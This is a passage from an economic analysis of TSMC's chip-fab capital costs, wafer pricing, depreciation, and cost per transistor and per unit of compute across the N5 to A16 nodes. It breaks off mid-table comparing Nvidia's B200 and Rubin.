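Chips at newer nodes take more steps to make. Applied Materials, one of the largest makers of chip equipment, counts more than 2,000 steps for a device at the newest nodes, including 500 for the transistor alone. Much of the rest is wiring. The AI processors now in development have more than 20 layers of metal (Applied Materials, *The Angstrom Era Explained*). More transistors need more connections, and fabs use most of their EUV exposures on the wiring and the contacts to it (Patel and Koch, *Clash of the Foundries*, 2024). Each added layer requires another round of processing, so the fab has to buy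 more of each machine to keep the same monthly output.

**Repeated patterning.** The first version of N3, called N3B, had several layers that were too fine for a single exposure. Patel and Ahmad count about 25 EUV layers in N3B, almost double the number in N5. In the scanner example above, going from 14 passes to 25 raises the cost from $23 million to $41 million per 1,000 wafers, at the same scanner price and speed. TSMC's later version, N3E, prints several layers with a single exposure each and needs only 19 EUV layers, which lowers the scanner cost to $31 million. Because the two versions have different capital costs, an estimate for "3 nm" should specify which one it covers.

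**Tools have become more expensive.** The best lithography machines cost roughly $10 million in 2002 and $120 million in 2020. The next type, High-NA EUV, costs about $400 million per machine, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to start using High-NA EUV lithography in 2030*. Its wider optics can print 8 nm features in one exposure, compared with 13 nm for current EUV machines.

Existing tool designs are getting more expensive too. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said the company had raised the year's budget because demand was growing and it was now paying inflated prices for tools. Some of the price increase may be an adjustment cost, which would shrink if the industry slowed down. At the IBS price, 100,000 wafers a month of 2 nm capacity would cost $56 billion. Equipment makes up about 80 percent of the initial cost of a fab, by Patel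 and Ahmad's estimate, so about $45 billion of this would go to tool makers. That is about a third of the $125 to $145 billion that Bajarin expects chip makers worldwide to spend on fab equipment in 2026.

Additional EUV scanners can't fully explain the increase in capital cost from 3 nm to 2 nm, although IBS attributes it mainly to them. The increase is $160 million per 1,000 wafers, and one extra EUV pass adds only $1.6 million in the scanner example. Even at $400 million per scanner, the price of a High-NA machine (which TSMC doesn't use for N2), scanners would explain the increase only if N2 needed 29 more passes than N3, and N3E has only 19 in total.

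The machines around the scanner add to the cost of a layer. Patel and Koch estimate that the tooling for a single layer that needs very precise alignment costs in the low hundreds of millions of dollars at a very large fab. If that fab makes 100,000 wafers a month, this is still only a few million dollars per 1,000 wafers of monthly capacity. An increase of $160 million therefore has to come from many additional steps, higher prices across the tool set, or both.

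**Gate-all-around transistors.** From about 2011 until N3, leading-edge transistors had a vertical fin of silicon with the gate wrapped around three sides. At N2, the current flows through a stack of thin horizontal sheets, and the gate surrounds each sheet, which gives it better control of the current. To make the stack, the fab grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium. It then etches away the silicon-germanium without damaging the silicon, and fills the narrow gaps with insulator and metal. Deposition and etching machines do most of this work, which may be why the number of scanners accounts for so little of the increase.

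**Power from the back of the wafer.** Until recently, all the wiring sat on top of the transistors, so power had to come down through 15 or more layers of metal, taking up space that signal wires could have used. A16 moves the power wiring to the back of the wafer. The fab finishes the front, turns the wafer over, bonds it to a second wafer for support and grinds away most of the original silicon. Then it builds the power wiring on the exposed back. Patel and Koch estimate that this increases the number of layers by up to 20 percent.

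The added cost depends on how the power wires reach the transistors. Intel runs a tall connection down beside each transistor, so the features on the back can be 150 to 250 nm apart, wide enough for cheaper lithography machines to print. TSMC connects directly to the underside of the transistor. Its contacts are about 50 nm apart, and the fab must align them to within 5 nm on a wafer that bonding has slightly distorted, which takes EUV or several exposures with an older machine. Removing the power wires from the front also saves money, because it leaves room to print the finest front layers with wider spacing. If a 20 percent increase in layers raised equipment costs by the same percentage, A16 would cost about $90 million more than N2 per 1,000 wafers. Bajarin's range for the two nodes is only $40 million wide, which implies that the new layers are cheaper than average.

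A14 will cost more than N2, and the increase must come from more steps of the existing kinds or from more expensive tools, because A14 will start without back-side power or High-NA scanners. The first version keeps its power wiring on the front, and a later variant, A12, moves it to the back in 2029. TSMC doesn't plan to use High-NA scanners in production until two years after A14 starts.

A company that converts an old line to a new node can keep many of the machines. Bajarin puts reuse at 60 to 70 percent in the last major transition, but says it is collapsing at the newest nodes because gate-all-around transistors and back-side power make much of the old equipment obsolete. This affects TSMC's budget more than the cost of a new fab, which needs a full set of machines anyway. With less equipment to reuse, chipmakers have to buy new machines for a larger share of the capacity they add.

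### What holds the increase down

Converting N5 lines to N3 still saves TSMC much of the cost of new equipment. At the IBS price of $400 million for capacity of 1,000 wafers a month, about $320 million goes to equipment. If TSMC can reuse 65 percent of that equipment by value and already has the building, it needs to buy only $112 million of new machines. At the 85 to 90 percent that Tom's Hardware reported for N5 tools in N3, it needs only $32 to $48 million. These figures are probably too low. The reuse percentages may be based on the number of machines rather than their value, and the machines that an N5 line lacks include EUV scanners, which are among the most expensive. N3 wafers take more steps, so a line that made 1,000 N5 wafers a month makes fewer N3 wafers. Conversion also ends the line's N5 output, and N5 still brings in a third of TSMC's wafer revenue.

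TSMC can also get more wafers from its existing machines. Wei said in January that using AI in its fabs had raised productivity by 1 or 2 percent at no cost. A 2 percent gain lowers the capital cost of N2 capacity from $560 million to $549 million per 1,000 wafers. These gains add up if repeated every year, and they arrive much sooner than a new fab. TSMC expects to depend on them and on moving work between N7, N5 and N3 until the fabs it is now paying for open in 2028 and 2029.

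TSMC has also changed how long it keeps expanding a node. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), an article with a Chinese transcript of the October 2026 call, reports that the company used to stop adding capacity once a node had reached its target. Because demand for N3 is strong, TSMC is now building new N3 fabs in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan for production in 2027 and 2028. For customers whose chips use N3, the marginal unit of capacity costs about $400 million by the IBS estimate, even though N2 is already available at $560 million.

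High-NA lithography is the clearest example of an avoided cost. TSMC has bought the scanners for research but isn't using them in production, Wei told shareholders in June 2026 (TechNews, *台積電股東會》魏哲家：台積電已購入 High-NA EUV 進行研發*, 2026). Whether a High-NA scanner saves money depends on how many ordinary EUV exposures it replaces. At the same speed, one pass through a $400 million High-NA scanner ties up as much capital as 3.3 passes through a $120 million ordinary one. The break-even point is actually lower, because ordinary EUV scanners cost more today than in 2020 and each exposure avoided also saves some deposition and etching. But High-NA optics expose only half the usual area at once, which raises the break-even point again because a large AI die needs two exposures that the fab must join precisely.

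A larger photomask would restore the full area. Huang (2026), in *TSMC, ASML's 2031 photomask target puts High NA EUV suppliers on the clock*, reports that TSMC and ASML, the Dutch company that makes the scanners, plan to replace the standard 6-inch mask with a 12-inch one. TSMC will start using High-NA in production in 2030 with the old masks, open a pilot line for the larger masks by 2031 and have them ready for volume production by 2033. Wei said in October that by 2030 High-NA would be mature and its cost suitable for production. The delay keeps a large expense out of A14, but TSMC will have to print some layers more than once until then.

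### Taiwan and Arizona

Based on published figures, American capacity looks almost three times as expensive as Taiwanese capacity. TSMC's plan for Fab 18 in Taiwan works out to $213 million per 1,000 wafers of monthly capacity. Its original plan for Arizona was $12 billion for 20,000 N5 wafers a month, or $600 million per 1,000.

Patel and Ahmad show that the Taiwanese figure covers only initial construction and equipment, while the Arizona figure includes all spending at the site from 2021 to 2029. They also argue that equipment costs about the same wherever the fab is. Since equipment is about 80 percent of the initial cost, the whole fab would cost only 20 percent more if construction cost twice as much in Arizona as in Taiwan, and 40 percent more if it cost three times as much. Construction would have to cost ten times as much to produce the full gap between $213 million and $600 million,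 so most of the gap must come from what each figure includes. A fab a quarter of the size would also cost more per wafer anywhere, because it spreads shared facilities over fewer wafers.

TSMC's accounts confirm that fabs abroad are more expensive, but they don't show how much of the difference is capital. In October 2026 the company expected its new overseas fabs to lower its overall gross margin by nearly 2 percentage points that year, and by 3 to 4 points later as more American fabs start up. These figures also reflect wages, materials and the low output of new fabs, and they are averaged across the whole company, including its much larger business in Taiwan.

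The latest total for Arizona is even harder to compare. In July 2026, TSMC added $100 billion to its plans, bringing the total to $265 billion. The money will pay for packaging plants as well as fabs, and Wei said there was no firm schedule. Dividing the total by any estimate of wafer capacity would repeat, on a larger scale, the mistake in the comparison with Fab 18.

The Arizona plans are more useful for comparing N5 with N3. In 2022 TSMC raised its planned spending there to $40 billion, for a monthly capacity of 20,000 N5 wafers and 30,000 N3 wafers. If the N5 part still cost $12 billion, the N3 part cost $28 billion, or $933 million per 1,000 wafers a month, which is 55 percent more than N5. If the N5 part cost $13 billion, as rumored at the time, N3 costs 38 percent more. Patel and Ahmad give both percentages and expect the true figure to lie between them. The ratio is more reliable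 than either cost estimate because both parts are at the same site and cover broadly the same kinds of spending. It may still be a little high, because TSMC planned to build the N3 fab later, at higher prices.

Applying this ratio to the IBS estimate of $400 million for 3 nm gives $258 to $290 million for N5. This range is between CSET's $201 million and Bajarin's $320 million, which suggests that CSET's figure is too low for a complete N5 fab and Bajarin's is somewhat high.

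## From capital outlay to the cost of a wafer

IBS estimates that capacity for 1,000 N2 wafers a month takes $560 million of capital, or about $46,700 for each wafer of annual capacity. The owner uses the equipment for years, so the capital charge per wafer is only part of this amount. The charge covers the value that the equipment loses and the return that the money could have earned elsewhere.

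### User cost and annuity

Suppose a company buys a machine for *q* dollars, uses it for a year and sells it. Let *r* be the interest rate, meaning the yearly return on an equally risky investment. Let δ be the share of its value that the machine loses in the year through wear and age, and *g* the rate at which the price of a new machine of the same type rises. The company could have had *q*(1 + *r*) by investing the money elsewhere, and instead it has the sale price, *q*(1 + *g*)(1 − δ). The difference is what the year's use of the machine cost:

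*c* = *q*(1 + *r*) − *q*(1 + *g*)(1 − δ) ≈ *q*(*r* + δ − *g*)

Economists call *c* the user cost of capital. The approximation leaves out the small term *g* times δ. With *r* at 10 percent, δ at 20 percent and steady machine prices, $46,700 of capital costs $14,000 in its first year. If new machines became 3 percent more expensive during the year, used machines would also sell for more, and the cost would fall to $12,600.

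This formula needs a resale value for every year, which outsiders can rarely observe for leading-edge tools. The annuity formula needs only a lifetime. It finds the equal yearly payment *A* that repays an investment of *K* dollars, with interest, over *T* years. The payments must be worth *K* today:

*K* = *A*/(1 + *r*) + *A*/(1 + *r*)² + … + *A*/(1 + *r*)^*T*

Summing the series and solving for *A* gives

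*A* = *rK* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*T*)

For an outlay of $46,700 at 10 percent interest, *A* is about $12,300 a wafer over five years and $7,600 over ten. The annuity is also a user cost that assumes a particular pattern of value loss. In the first year of the five-year case, $4,700 of the $12,300 is interest, and the remaining $7,600 is lost value, equal to 16 percent of what the equipment was worth.

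An interest rate of 10 percent is close to the 9.5 percent that TSMC used to discount future cash flows when it tested the value of its goodwill for its 2025 accounts. TSMC paid only 1.5 to 2.05 percent on the Taiwan-dollar bonds it sold that year, but its lenders bear little of the risk that a new fab will stand idle. The interest rate matters less than the assumed lifetime. Over five years, the charge is $10,800 at 5 percent and $13,900 at 15 percent.

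Buildings last longer than tools. TSMC writes off machinery over five years, clean rooms and power systems over ten, and the main plant buildings over twenty. If tools make up 80 percent of the capital, as Patel and Ahmad estimate, each wafer of annual capacity requires $37,300 of tools and $9,300 of buildings. The table applies the annuity formula to tools and buildings separately, at 10 percent interest.

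| Lifetime | Charge per wafer, full capacity | Charge per wafer, 85 percent of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Everything 5 years | $12,300 | $14,500 |
| Tools 5 years, buildings 10 | $11,400 | $13,400 |
| Tools 5 years, buildings 20 | $10,900 | $12,900 |
| Everything 10 years | $7,600 | $8,900 |
| Tools 10 years, buildings 20 | $7,200 | $8,400 |

### Idle capacity and slow starts

The yearly charge is the same however many wafers the fab makes, so the charge per wafer is 18 percent higher at 85 percent of capacity than at full capacity. For a long-run cost, the right utilization figure is the average the owner expects over the life of the fab, including bad years, even if the fab is full today.

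Both formulas also assume that production starts as soon as the owner pays. If a company spends the money an average of one year before the first wafer, the extra year of interest raises the five-year charge from $12,300 to $13,500. At the end of 2025, TSMC had NT$1,519 billion (about $48 billion) in unfinished buildings and equipment awaiting installation, more than the remaining book value of all its working tools (NT$1,437 billion).

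*TSMC Q1 Earnings*, from the newsletter techsoda (2026), reports that Wei told analysts a new fab needs two to three years after it is built to reach full production. If a fab with all its tools in place made a third of its planned output in the first year and two-thirds in the second, the five-year charge would be about $16,000 a wafer. In practice, the slow start raises the charge by less, because companies install tools in stages.

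### Accounting life and economic life

An asset's accounting life is the period over which its owner writes off its cost, and its economic life is the period over which it is worth using. TSMC's tools outlast their five-year accounting life. In 2025 the company recorded NT$590 billion of depreciation on machinery. With equal yearly write-offs over five years, the tools still being depreciated had cost about NT$2,950 billion. All of TSMC's machinery had cost about NT$6,000 billion, so roughly half of its tools, by original cost, were past their accounting life. It retired only about 1 percent of them that year.

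Some of these tools may be idle, but TSMC still earned 19 percent of its 2025 wafer revenue from nodes older than 16 nm, all of which had been in production for more than ten years. This suggests that ten years is a better guess than five for how long a tool lasts.

It doesn't follow that a new N2 wafer should bear only the ten-year charge of $7,600. A line usually earns most while its node is new, so its early wafers should carry more of the capital. If the yearly charge falls by a fraction *d* each year, the first year's charge is

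*A*₁ = *K*(*r* + *d*) / (1 − ((1 − *d*)/(1 + *r*))^*T*)

For a very long life, the formula becomes *K*(*r* + *d*), which is the user cost formula with steady machine prices. With *d* at 10 percent and a ten-year life, the charge starts at $10,800 and falls to $4,200 in the tenth year. The first-year charge is close to the $11,400 in the table for tools written off over five years and buildings over ten. So the five-year life is too short for the machines but gives a reasonable capital charge for a wafer on a new node.

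The accounting cost of a wafer drops sharply once the chipmaker has written off the line's equipment. If TSMC wrote off an N2 line in equal annual amounts, depreciation would be $8,400 a wafer for five years, then $900 for the buildings alone. With $5,000 of other costs, the accounting cost would fall from $13,400 to $5,900. Jones likewise finds that manufacturing cost falls by more than half after the equipment is written off. Foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, typically keep part of that saving, so they earn lower margins on new nodes than on old ones.

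Only the earliest N3 tools are now approaching this point. An analyst on TSMC's first-quarter call in 2026 noted that they entered service in 2022 and should be fully depreciated by 2027, techsoda reports. The chief financial officer gave no number but said that margins after full depreciation are "generally very high." The N3 fabs due to open in 2027 and 2028 will each start a new five-year depreciation period.

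An old tool still has an economic cost if it has another use. In the user cost formula, *q* is the machine's current value, regardless of what its owner paid for it or has written off. TSMC moves N5 tools to N3 production, so keeping one on N5 means giving up N3 output or buying another tool. Suppose the tools on an old line are still worth 30 percent of their original $37,300 cost. With interest of 10 percent and a value loss of 20 percent, using them costs about $3,400 a wafer, even though depreciation in the accounts is zero.

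### CSET's depreciation rate

CSET's wafer prices are an example of how this step can go wrong. CSET priced a 5 nm wafer by multiplying its capital figure of $16,746 by a depreciation rate of 25.29 percent, which gives $4,235. It then divided by 24.93 percent, depreciation's average share of TSMC's revenue from 2004 to 2018. The result is $16,988, the figure given in *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs 17000*.

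Jones objects that CSET's depreciation rate doesn't fit TSMC's practice. A company that writes off equipment evenly over five years and facilities over ten depreciates a new line by less than 20 percent a year, or 18 percent if tools are 80 percent of the capital. A 90 nm line was fully depreciated by 2020. At 18 percent, CSET's method would price the 5 nm wafer at about $12,100. Dividing by depreciation's company-wide share of revenue is also doubtful, because that share is larger on a new node. Both errors raise the 5 nm price, and Jones finds CSET's price too high at 5 nm and too low at 90 nm.

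The 25.29 percent rate happens to be close to the 26.4 percent that the annuity formula gives for five years at 10 percent interest. CSET's $4,235 is therefore a fair capital charge for its capital figure, including the return on capital. But CSET treated it as depreciation alone and then added TSMC's full operating profit, so it counted the return twice.

### The other costs of a wafer

Jones divides the remaining manufacturing cost into the blank wafer, labor, equipment maintenance, facilities and consumables. Facilities include power, purified water, waste disposal and insurance, and consumables include hundreds of materials. He estimates maintenance as a percentage of equipment investment, so more expensive tools also raise running costs in his model.

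The available sources differ on how much equipment and labor contribute to the cost of a wafer. Depreciation made up 42 percent of TSMC's cost of revenue in 2025, and employee costs made up 15 percent. Nearly all of the remaining 43 percent was for blank wafers, other materials, power, maintenance and outside services, which the company does not list separately. TechInsights' *TSMC'S True Cost* (2025) puts equipment at well over two-thirds of the cost of a wafer and labor at less than 2 percent.

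TSMC's figures include packaging and many old production lines that are fully depreciated, which explains much of the difference in equipment's share. The difference in labor's share is harder to explain. About a quarter of TSMC's employee costs are profit-sharing bonuses, but even without them labor would be more than a tenth of the cost of revenue. TechInsights uses its low labor share to argue that processing a wafer costs less than 10 percent more in Arizona than in Taiwan, although American wages are about three times as high. If labor were a tenth of the cost, tripling wages alone would add 20 percent, unless the Arizona fab needed fewer people.

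These sources imply that an N2 wafer's costs other than tools and buildings are between about $2,800 and $7,000. The low figure comes from treating $7,500 of yearly tool depreciation as two-thirds of the wafer's cost. The high figure is 23 percent of a $30,000 selling price, the share of TSMC's overall revenue that went to costs other than depreciation. The next table uses $5,000, near the middle. It keeps this figure per wafer constant at lower output, although some of these costs, such as wages, don't fall with production.

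| Cost per N2 wafer | Full capacity | 85 percent of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Tools, 5 years at 10 percent | $9,848 | $11,586 |
| Buildings, 10 years at 10 percent | $1,519 | $1,787 |
| Materials, labor, power and maintenance | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Total | $16,367 | $18,373 |

The total is uncertain by several thousand dollars. If earnings were spread evenly over ten years for the tools and twenty for the buildings, the total would be about $12,200 at full capacity.

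### Wafer prices and margins

TSMC does not publish its wafer prices. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike* cites an unofficial China Times report that an N2 wafer would cost more than $30,000, up from the roughly $25,000 previously expected. The article puts N3 at about $18,500 and N4 or N5 at about $15,000, and notes that prices vary with the customer and the volume. Epoch AI assumes $20,000 for N3.

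TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after manufacturing costs, provides a check on the N2 price. It fell by 1.3 percentage points to 66.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, mainly because N2 production was growing, according to the transcript in 张. N2 brought in 8 percent of wafer revenue that quarter, and probably about 7 percent of total revenue, since wafers made up 86 percent of the total in 2025. If N2 caused the whole fall and had brought in almost no revenue the quarter before, its gross margin was about 49 percent. At $30,000 a wafer, that implies a manufacturing cost of about $15,300.

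Gross margin deducts depreciation but no return on capital. On that basis, the worked example gives a cost of $14,900 per wafer at 85 percent of capacity, so the reported price is at least plausible. This check is fragile, because N2's margin would be only about 39 percent if savings elsewhere had offset another 0.7 points of dilution. Some of a new line's costs will also fall over time.

A wafer's price is a poor measure of its resource cost, which includes a normal return on capital but no profit above that. Even at 85 percent of capacity, the example leaves $11,600 of the reported $30,000 price after the costs it counts. Some of this pays for research and administration, which took 9 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2025, but much of it is profit that TSMC can earn because customers have few alternatives. For the whole company, operating profit in 2025 minus a 10 percent return on the book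 value of its plant was 41 percent of revenue. Book value is low because TSMC writes off tools quickly, but the figure is still 27 percent if the plant is valued at its original cost, with no deduction for age.

Prices can also move without a matching change in cost. TSMC plans to charge 5 to 10 percent more in 2027, even for old nodes such as 28 nm, according to a Nikkei report summarized in *TSMC Plans To Raise Semiconductor Prices By 10% In 2027* (Sohail, 2026). More expensive materials and new fabs abroad may explain part of the increase, but depreciation cannot explain it at old nodes, because TSMC wrote off those lines years ago. Tom's Hardware's *Producing wafers at TSMC Arizona is only 10% more expensive* mentions a rumored 30 percent premium for American-made chips, three times the cost difference that TechInsights estimates.

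Subsidies distort the accounts in the other direction. TSMC received NT$76 billion in government grants in 2025 and subtracts such grants from the cost of its assets, which lowers its depreciation. The fabs still used the concrete, machines and labor that the grants paid for, so a measure of resource cost should add the grants back.

The size of the increase from N3 to N2 depends on the measure. The reported price of an N2 wafer is 62 percent higher than that of an N3 wafer. Applying the same method to the IBS capital estimates gives a 25 percent rise in resource cost if the other costs stay at $5,000, and a 40 percent rise if they grow as fast as capital. But at the earlier expected price of $25,000 for N2, the price increase is only 35 percent, so it is unclear whether prices have risen faster than costs.

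## From the wafer to the transistor and to computing power

A wafer on a newer node costs more to make but holds more transistors. By the estimates above, the resource cost of a wafer rises about 25 percent from N3 to N2, so N2 transistors are cheaper only if each wafer yields at least 25 percent more of them.

### Cost per transistor, node by node

The cost of a working transistor is the cost of the wafer divided by the number of working transistors on it:

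cost per transistor = *W* / (*A* × *D* × *Y*)

Here *W* is the cost of the wafer, *A* the area that whole dies cover, *D* the density in transistors per square millimeter, and *Y* the die yield. Flamm (2004), in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, uses an equivalent formula to show how Moore's law once lowered the cost of transistors. If each node halves the area of a transistor, and the cost of processing a square centimeter of silicon stays the same, a new node every three years makes transistors 21 percent cheaper each year.

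A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm². Large AI chips use rectangular dies of about 800 mm², and only about 62 of them fit on the wafer, covering about 49,600 mm² in total. Epoch AI puts the yield for dies of this size in Nvidia's B200 accelerator at 40 to 70 percent, with 60 percent most likely. At 60 percent, the wafer has about 29,800 mm² of working silicon.

TSMC does not publish densities in transistors per square millimeter. Angstronomics, a newsletter on chip manufacturing, calculated the density of N5 from microscope images of an Apple processor. The rows of transistors were 210 nm high and the gates 51 nm apart. A standard industry formula, which averages the densities of a small circuit and a large one, gives 138 million transistors per mm² for these dimensions. Angstronomics puts N3E at 215 million. Jones (2025), in *IEDM 2025*, reports that TSMC claims N2 is at least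 15 percent denser than the previous node, apparently N3E, which gives at least 247 million.

The next table uses wafer prices from Tom's Hardware. Its cost estimates use the previous section's method and assume that fabs run at full capacity, with $5,000 of non-capital costs at every node. The capital cost for N5 is $274 million per 1,000 wafers a month, the middle of the range derived from the Arizona plans.

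| | N5 | N3 | N2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density (million per mm²) | 138 | 215 | 247 |
| Working transistors per wafer | 4.1 trillion | 6.4 trillion | 7.4 trillion |
| Wafer price | $15,000 | $18,500 | $30,000 |
| Price per billion transistors | $3.65 | $2.89 | $4.08 |
| Estimated wafer cost | $10,600 | $13,100 | $16,400 |
| Cost per billion transistors | $2.57 | $2.05 | $2.23 |

A transistor became about 20 percent cheaper both to make and to buy from N5 to N3. From N3 to N2, it became 9 percent more expensive to make and 41 percent more expensive to buy.

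Both steps depend on uncertain inputs. If materials, labor and other running costs rose as fast as capital, the cost would fall only 6 percent at N3 and rise 22 percent at N2. The N2 price is the least reliable number in the table. Jones doubts that large customers pay $30,000, and TechInsights, which publishes Jones's cost models, has been right to doubt a quoted price before. Customers told it that N3 wafers would cost $20,000 to $25,000, but its later analysis of TSMC's accounts put the high-volume price thousands of dollars below $20,000. TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) cites a report that N2 wafers cost only 10 to 20 percent more than N3 wafers. If so, the price of a transistor at N2 is within about 4 percent of its price at N3.

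On these figures, the cost per transistor fell slightly at N3. At N2 it barely changes under the most favorable price report and rises under the others, although many people in the industry believe that transistors still get slightly cheaper with each node.

### Evidence for a stall and for a decline

Some engineers think the decline ended much earlier. Milind Shah of Google presented a chart of transistor costs in a short course at the 2023 International Electron Devices Meeting (IEDM). Or-Bach reports its conclusion in the trade magazine Semiconductor Digest: the decline "stalled at 28 nm" and costs have been flat from node to node since then. Previously, each new node had cut the cost of a transistor to about 70 percent of its previous level. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* describes the same finding as a cost increase since 2012, when TSMC began mass production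 at 28 nm.

Or-Bach, who had predicted the stall in 2014, runs a company that develops ways of stacking chips as an alternative to shrinking transistors. The article does not give the wafer costs, yields or densities behind Shah's chart. There is also less independent confirmation than the number of similar charts suggests. According to a blog post from the design software company Cadence, Greg Yeric of the chip designer ARM said at an earlier IEDM that all the graphs of rising transistor costs came from a single IBS report. The N3 and N2 capital costs in the table above also come from IBS.

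Samsung's director of foundry marketing said in 2015 that transistors cost more at 14 nm than before, but Intel told investors the same year that its transistors were getting cheaper faster than ever. In *Measuring Moore's Law*, Flamm (2020) reconstructs the numbers from Intel's chart. Between the 130 nm node in 2002 and the 14 nm node in 2014, the cost of processing a square millimeter of silicon rose 2.5-fold, but the area of a transistor fell by about 96 percent. A transistor in 2014 therefore cost about a ninth as much as in 2002.

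Flamm found that Intel had revised its figures for past declines in transistor cost. In 2012 the company had shown costs falling by about 30 percent a year in the mid-2000s and by about 18 percent a year after 2007. The 2015 chart replaced the early figures with declines of 12 to 18 percent and showed the decline speeding up at the newest nodes. Flamm thinks Intel had probably switched from the density of actual chips to a theoretical density, which ignores the extra space that wiring takes up. Intel also shipped its 10 nm node about two years late. Even if its forecast for the cost of a 10 nm transistor was correct, the delay cut the annual decline from 21 percent to less than 10 percent.

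Processor prices are another kind of evidence, but estimates of how fast they fell differ widely. Flamm reports that the economists Byrne, Oliner and Sichel found a quality-adjusted decline in Intel processor prices of 42 percent a year from 2009 to 2013. Flamm's own index fell by only 3.5 percent a year from late 2010 to mid-2014. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel measured quality by a single benchmark score, while Flamm also included features such as memory, the number of cores and power use. Flamm cites a later test by Sawyer and So, which found that including such features makes the measured decline much smaller. Prices also include Intel's profit, which was growing, so costs may have fallen faster than prices.

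Flamm concludes that the decline had slowed greatly by the late 2010s, but does not claim that it had stopped everywhere. Flamm also suggests that scale explains much of the difference between Intel and its rivals. A set of photomasks for a 14 nm chip cost $10 to $18 million. Spread over 5,000 wafers, that is $2,000 to $3,600 a wafer, which could cancel the saving from smaller transistors. Intel made hundreds of millions of processors a year, so it could spread the cost over many more wafers.

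The makers of the best-selling AI chips are in Intel's position. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has shipped 4.5 to 5 million chips of its Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. With two dies per chip and the yield above, even the lower figure takes about 240,000 wafers, so an $18 million set of masks would add $75 to the cost of each wafer. Masks for newer nodes cost more, but at this volume they would still be a small part of a wafer's cost. Mask costs can explain why a small company sees no saving from a new node, but not why Nvidia would see none.

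### Why the estimates differ

The highest recent estimate comes from the Creative Strategies model. Bajarin puts the cost of a billion transistors on a large AI die at about $5.40 for N5 and about $11 for A16, with a plausible range for A16 from the high single digits to the low teens. At the low end, *TSMC's 2nm Wafers Cost $30,000 Each*, an article on the website Live in the Future, gives $1.32 for N5. Different assumptions in the formula can account for the whole gap. Each row of the next table changes one assumption and keeps the changes above it.

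| Assumption for N5 | Cost per billion transistors |
|---|---|
| $16,000 wafer, 171 million transistors per mm², no waste or defects | $1.32 |
| $15,000 wafer | $1.24 |
| 92 million transistors per mm² | $2.31 |
| Only whole 800 mm² dies count | $3.29 |
| 60 percent of dies work | $5.48 |
| Estimated cost of the wafer ($10,600) instead of its price | $3.86 |

The largest difference comes from density. Outsiders produced the old estimate of 171 million transistors per mm² by multiplying the density of TSMC's N7 node by the company's claimed improvement. Angstronomics explains that TSMC had based that claim on the area of one processor core, which designers can lay out in many ways. The measured 138 million is also too high for many AI chips, because fast transistors take up more room than the densest ones. N5's high-performance version fits only 92 million per mm², close to the average for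 Nvidia's H100.

**Die size and yield.** Large dies waste more of the edge of the wafer, and each one is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random and 60 percent of 800 mm² dies work, about 94 percent of 100 mm² dies should work. With less edge waste as well, a wafer of the smaller dies has almost twice as much good silicon, so transistors in a phone processor can cost about half as much as those in an AI chip made on the same kind of wafer. Yield also depends on what counts as a working chip. Flamm notes that Intel disables faulty circuits and sells the rest of the processor as a cheaper model.

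Bajarin calls the estimate a manufacturing cost, but the sensitivity range includes variation in wafer prices, and the last two rows suggest that the $5.40 includes TSMC's profit. If so, it is a cost to Nvidia but not a resource cost.

Logic transistors can also get cheaper without lowering the average price per transistor across a whole chip, because other circuits shrink less. TSMC's rough guide for a typical chip is 50 percent logic, 30 percent on-chip memory and 20 percent analog circuits. Or-Bach says that memory cells stopped shrinking at 5 nm, and analog circuits shrink very little. If only the logic half of an N5 chip shrinks at N3, about 22 percent more transistors fit in the same area, compared with 56 percent if the whole chip shrank. The wafer price rises 23 percent, so the price per transistor stays about the same. Shah's flat line could therefore be right for this kind of chip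 even though logic transistors got cheaper.

Bajarin's figure of $11 per billion transistors for A16 is harder to reproduce. If high-performance transistors became denser at the same rate as those in the first table, a $30,000 wafer would cost about $6.10 per billion transistors. Reaching $11 would take a wafer price of about $54,000, a yield of 33 percent, or a combination such as $40,000 and 45 percent. A16 wafers will probably cost more than N2 wafers, and early yields may be poor, so a rise in cost per transistor is plausible. But for that cost to have doubled since N5, several of these factors would have to be unfavorable at once, or AI chips would have to fail to use the density gain.

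Nvidia's recent chips did use the gain from N3. The B200 has 208 billion transistors on two dies of about 800 mm². Nvidia says its successor, Rubin, has 336 billion, and HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* reports that Rubin also has two dies of about 800 mm². Epoch AI prices the B200's wafers at $17,000 and N3 wafers at $20,000. At equal yields, transistors on Rubin are therefore 27 percent cheaper than on the B200, and Rubin's yield would have to fall from 60 to 44 percent to cancel the saving. The true saving is probably smaller, because Nvidia moved some circuits to separate small chips and the count of 336 billion seems to include them.

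### Computing power per wafer

AI companies buy arithmetic rather than transistors, so a further step matters:

cost per unit of compute = cost per transistor × transistors per unit of compute

If designers get more arithmetic from each transistor, computing gets cheaper even when transistors do not. They can do this by making transistors switch faster, giving more of the chip's area to arithmetic, or using numbers with fewer bits.

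Faster switching used to provide most of the gain. Flamm finds that Intel desktop processors improved by about 60 percent a year on standard tests in the late 1990s. Clock rates stalled around 2004 because faster chips overheated. Designers used the extra transistors for more cores, which help only when software can divide its work among them, and yearly gains fell to between 17 and 25 percent. This limit affects AI less because most of its work is multiplying large tables of numbers, which is easy to divide among cores.

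Whether a new node saves money can still depend on how much faster its transistors are. Jones reports that N2 offers either 15 percent more speed or 30 percent less power than the previous node. If a designer takes the whole gain as speed, the 9 percent rise in the estimated cost of a transistor becomes a 6 percent fall in the cost of computing. At the reported wafer price of $30,000, computing on N2 is 23 percent more expensive than on N3 even with that speed gain. This calculation leaves out the electricity saved if the designer takes the gain as lower power.

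The Blackwell B200 and Rubin can be compared at the same precision, the number of digits used in each calculation. Nvidia says Rubin performs 4 petaflops, or 4 million billion operations per second, in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training AI models. *Vera Rubin Decoded Pt. 2*, a Korean analysis from valley.town, puts that at 1.6 times Blackwell's speed. The table assumes 62 dies per wafer and a 60 percent yield for both chips, and ignores packaging losses.

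| | B200 | Rubin | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer price | $17,000 | $20,000 | +18% |
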